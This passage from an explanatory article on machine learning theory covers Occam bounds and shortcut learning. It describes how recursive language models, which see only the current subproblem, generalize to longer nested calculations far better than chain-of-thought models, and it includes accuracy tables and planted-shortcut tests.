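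The candidate rules use separate sets of features, so the predicted switch is sudden, but real networks changed gradually and used both features for a while. Natural images have many overlapping features that each predict a little, so there may be no single dominant feature to switch from. The experiments used small networks with two hidden layers because estimating each description length requires many training runs.

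Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of data could sometimes protect a learner from complex, unreliable features. This would be hard in practice because accuracy on data from the original conditions keeps improving beyond the upper end of the range, even though the network has begun to use the watermark. Detecting the problem would require some images from changed conditions. Distrusting simple solutions doesn't help here either, since the unreliable rule is now the most complex of the three.

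They also propose that pretraining, in which a network first learns from other data, shortens the description of the reliable rule because the network already contains part of it. The range would then start at smaller datasets. If pretraining also made the environment easier to recognise, the range would also end at smaller datasets.

### Limiting what the learner can read

Besides changing the amount of data or the weight on simplicity, one can change the description language so that it cannot express shortcuts. Yang, Li and colleagues examined this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), using nested calculations such as add(square(double(2)), 1) and keeping only the last digit of each result. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes every step into one growing text and reads all of it before writing the next step. A recursive model starts a new text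 for each subproblem, such as square(4), and passes back only the answer.

Both models can learn from the same worked calculations, but their description languages differ. A chain-of-thought rule can use anything in the text, while a rule in the recursive language has a finite length only if it depends solely on the current subproblem.

The recursive and chain-of-thought models differ little on new calculations similar to the training ones. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought transformer larger by a constant factor can work out the current subproblem from the whole text and then apply the recursive rule. The rule is therefore at most a constant factor longer in the broader language, plus a fixed number of bits, and the Occam bound changes accordingly. In their experiments, the recursive model became accurate with fewer examples, but the chain-of-thought model caught up.

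The bound doesn't imply that the two learners choose the same rule. Suppose a learner must recognise strings that consist of some 0s followed by equally many 1s, and has seen every string of up to four digits. Of these, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings can be shorter than one that compares the number of 0s and 1s, and it fits all the examples, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

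Yang and colleagues prove this for learners that fit every example. Suppose chain-of-thought learning finds a rule that is strictly shorter than every recursive rule that fits the data. Then for at least one subproblem, the shorter rule gives the right answer inside a training text but a different answer when the subproblem stands alone. If the rule answered all these subproblems correctly on their own, the recursive learner could use the same rule at the same length, which contradicts the assumption that every recursive rule is longer.

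They trained six-layer transformers on calculations whose full text had at most 595 tokens, the units in which a language model reads. On new calculations within that limit, both models were almost always right. The results on longer ones were:

| Length of the text, relative to the limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
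| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

An accuracy near 10% is about what guessing the last digit would give. The recursive model did worse on the longest calculations because some of their subproblems were longer than any in training.

Yang and colleagues tested whether shortcuts could cause such failures by planting some in the training data. In one test, a value from deep inside each training calculation always equalled the final answer. When they broke this link, the chain-of-thought model gave the right answer in 7.0% of cases and the planted value in 92.7%. The recursive model, which had no access to the planted value, was right 87.3% of the time. Across six such tests, accuracy was at most 14.7% for the chain-of-thought model and at least 86.0% for the recursive model.

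These transformers learned by ordinary training, without a penalty on description length, so the results agree with the theory but don't test a learner that minimises length. The guarantee for the recursive model also covers only subproblems that appeared in its training, though they can be part of any larger calculation.

More varied data can achieve part of the same effect. If the training set also contains each subproblem on its own, no rule that fits all the examples can be shorter than the best recursive rule. A learner could still settle on a shortcut of equal length, or on a longer one if it doesn't find the shortest rule.

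Hiding the rest of the text works because the designers know that the answer to a subproblem never depends on that text. Doing the same for the photographs of birds would mean hiding the background, which requires knowing which pixels belong to the bird.
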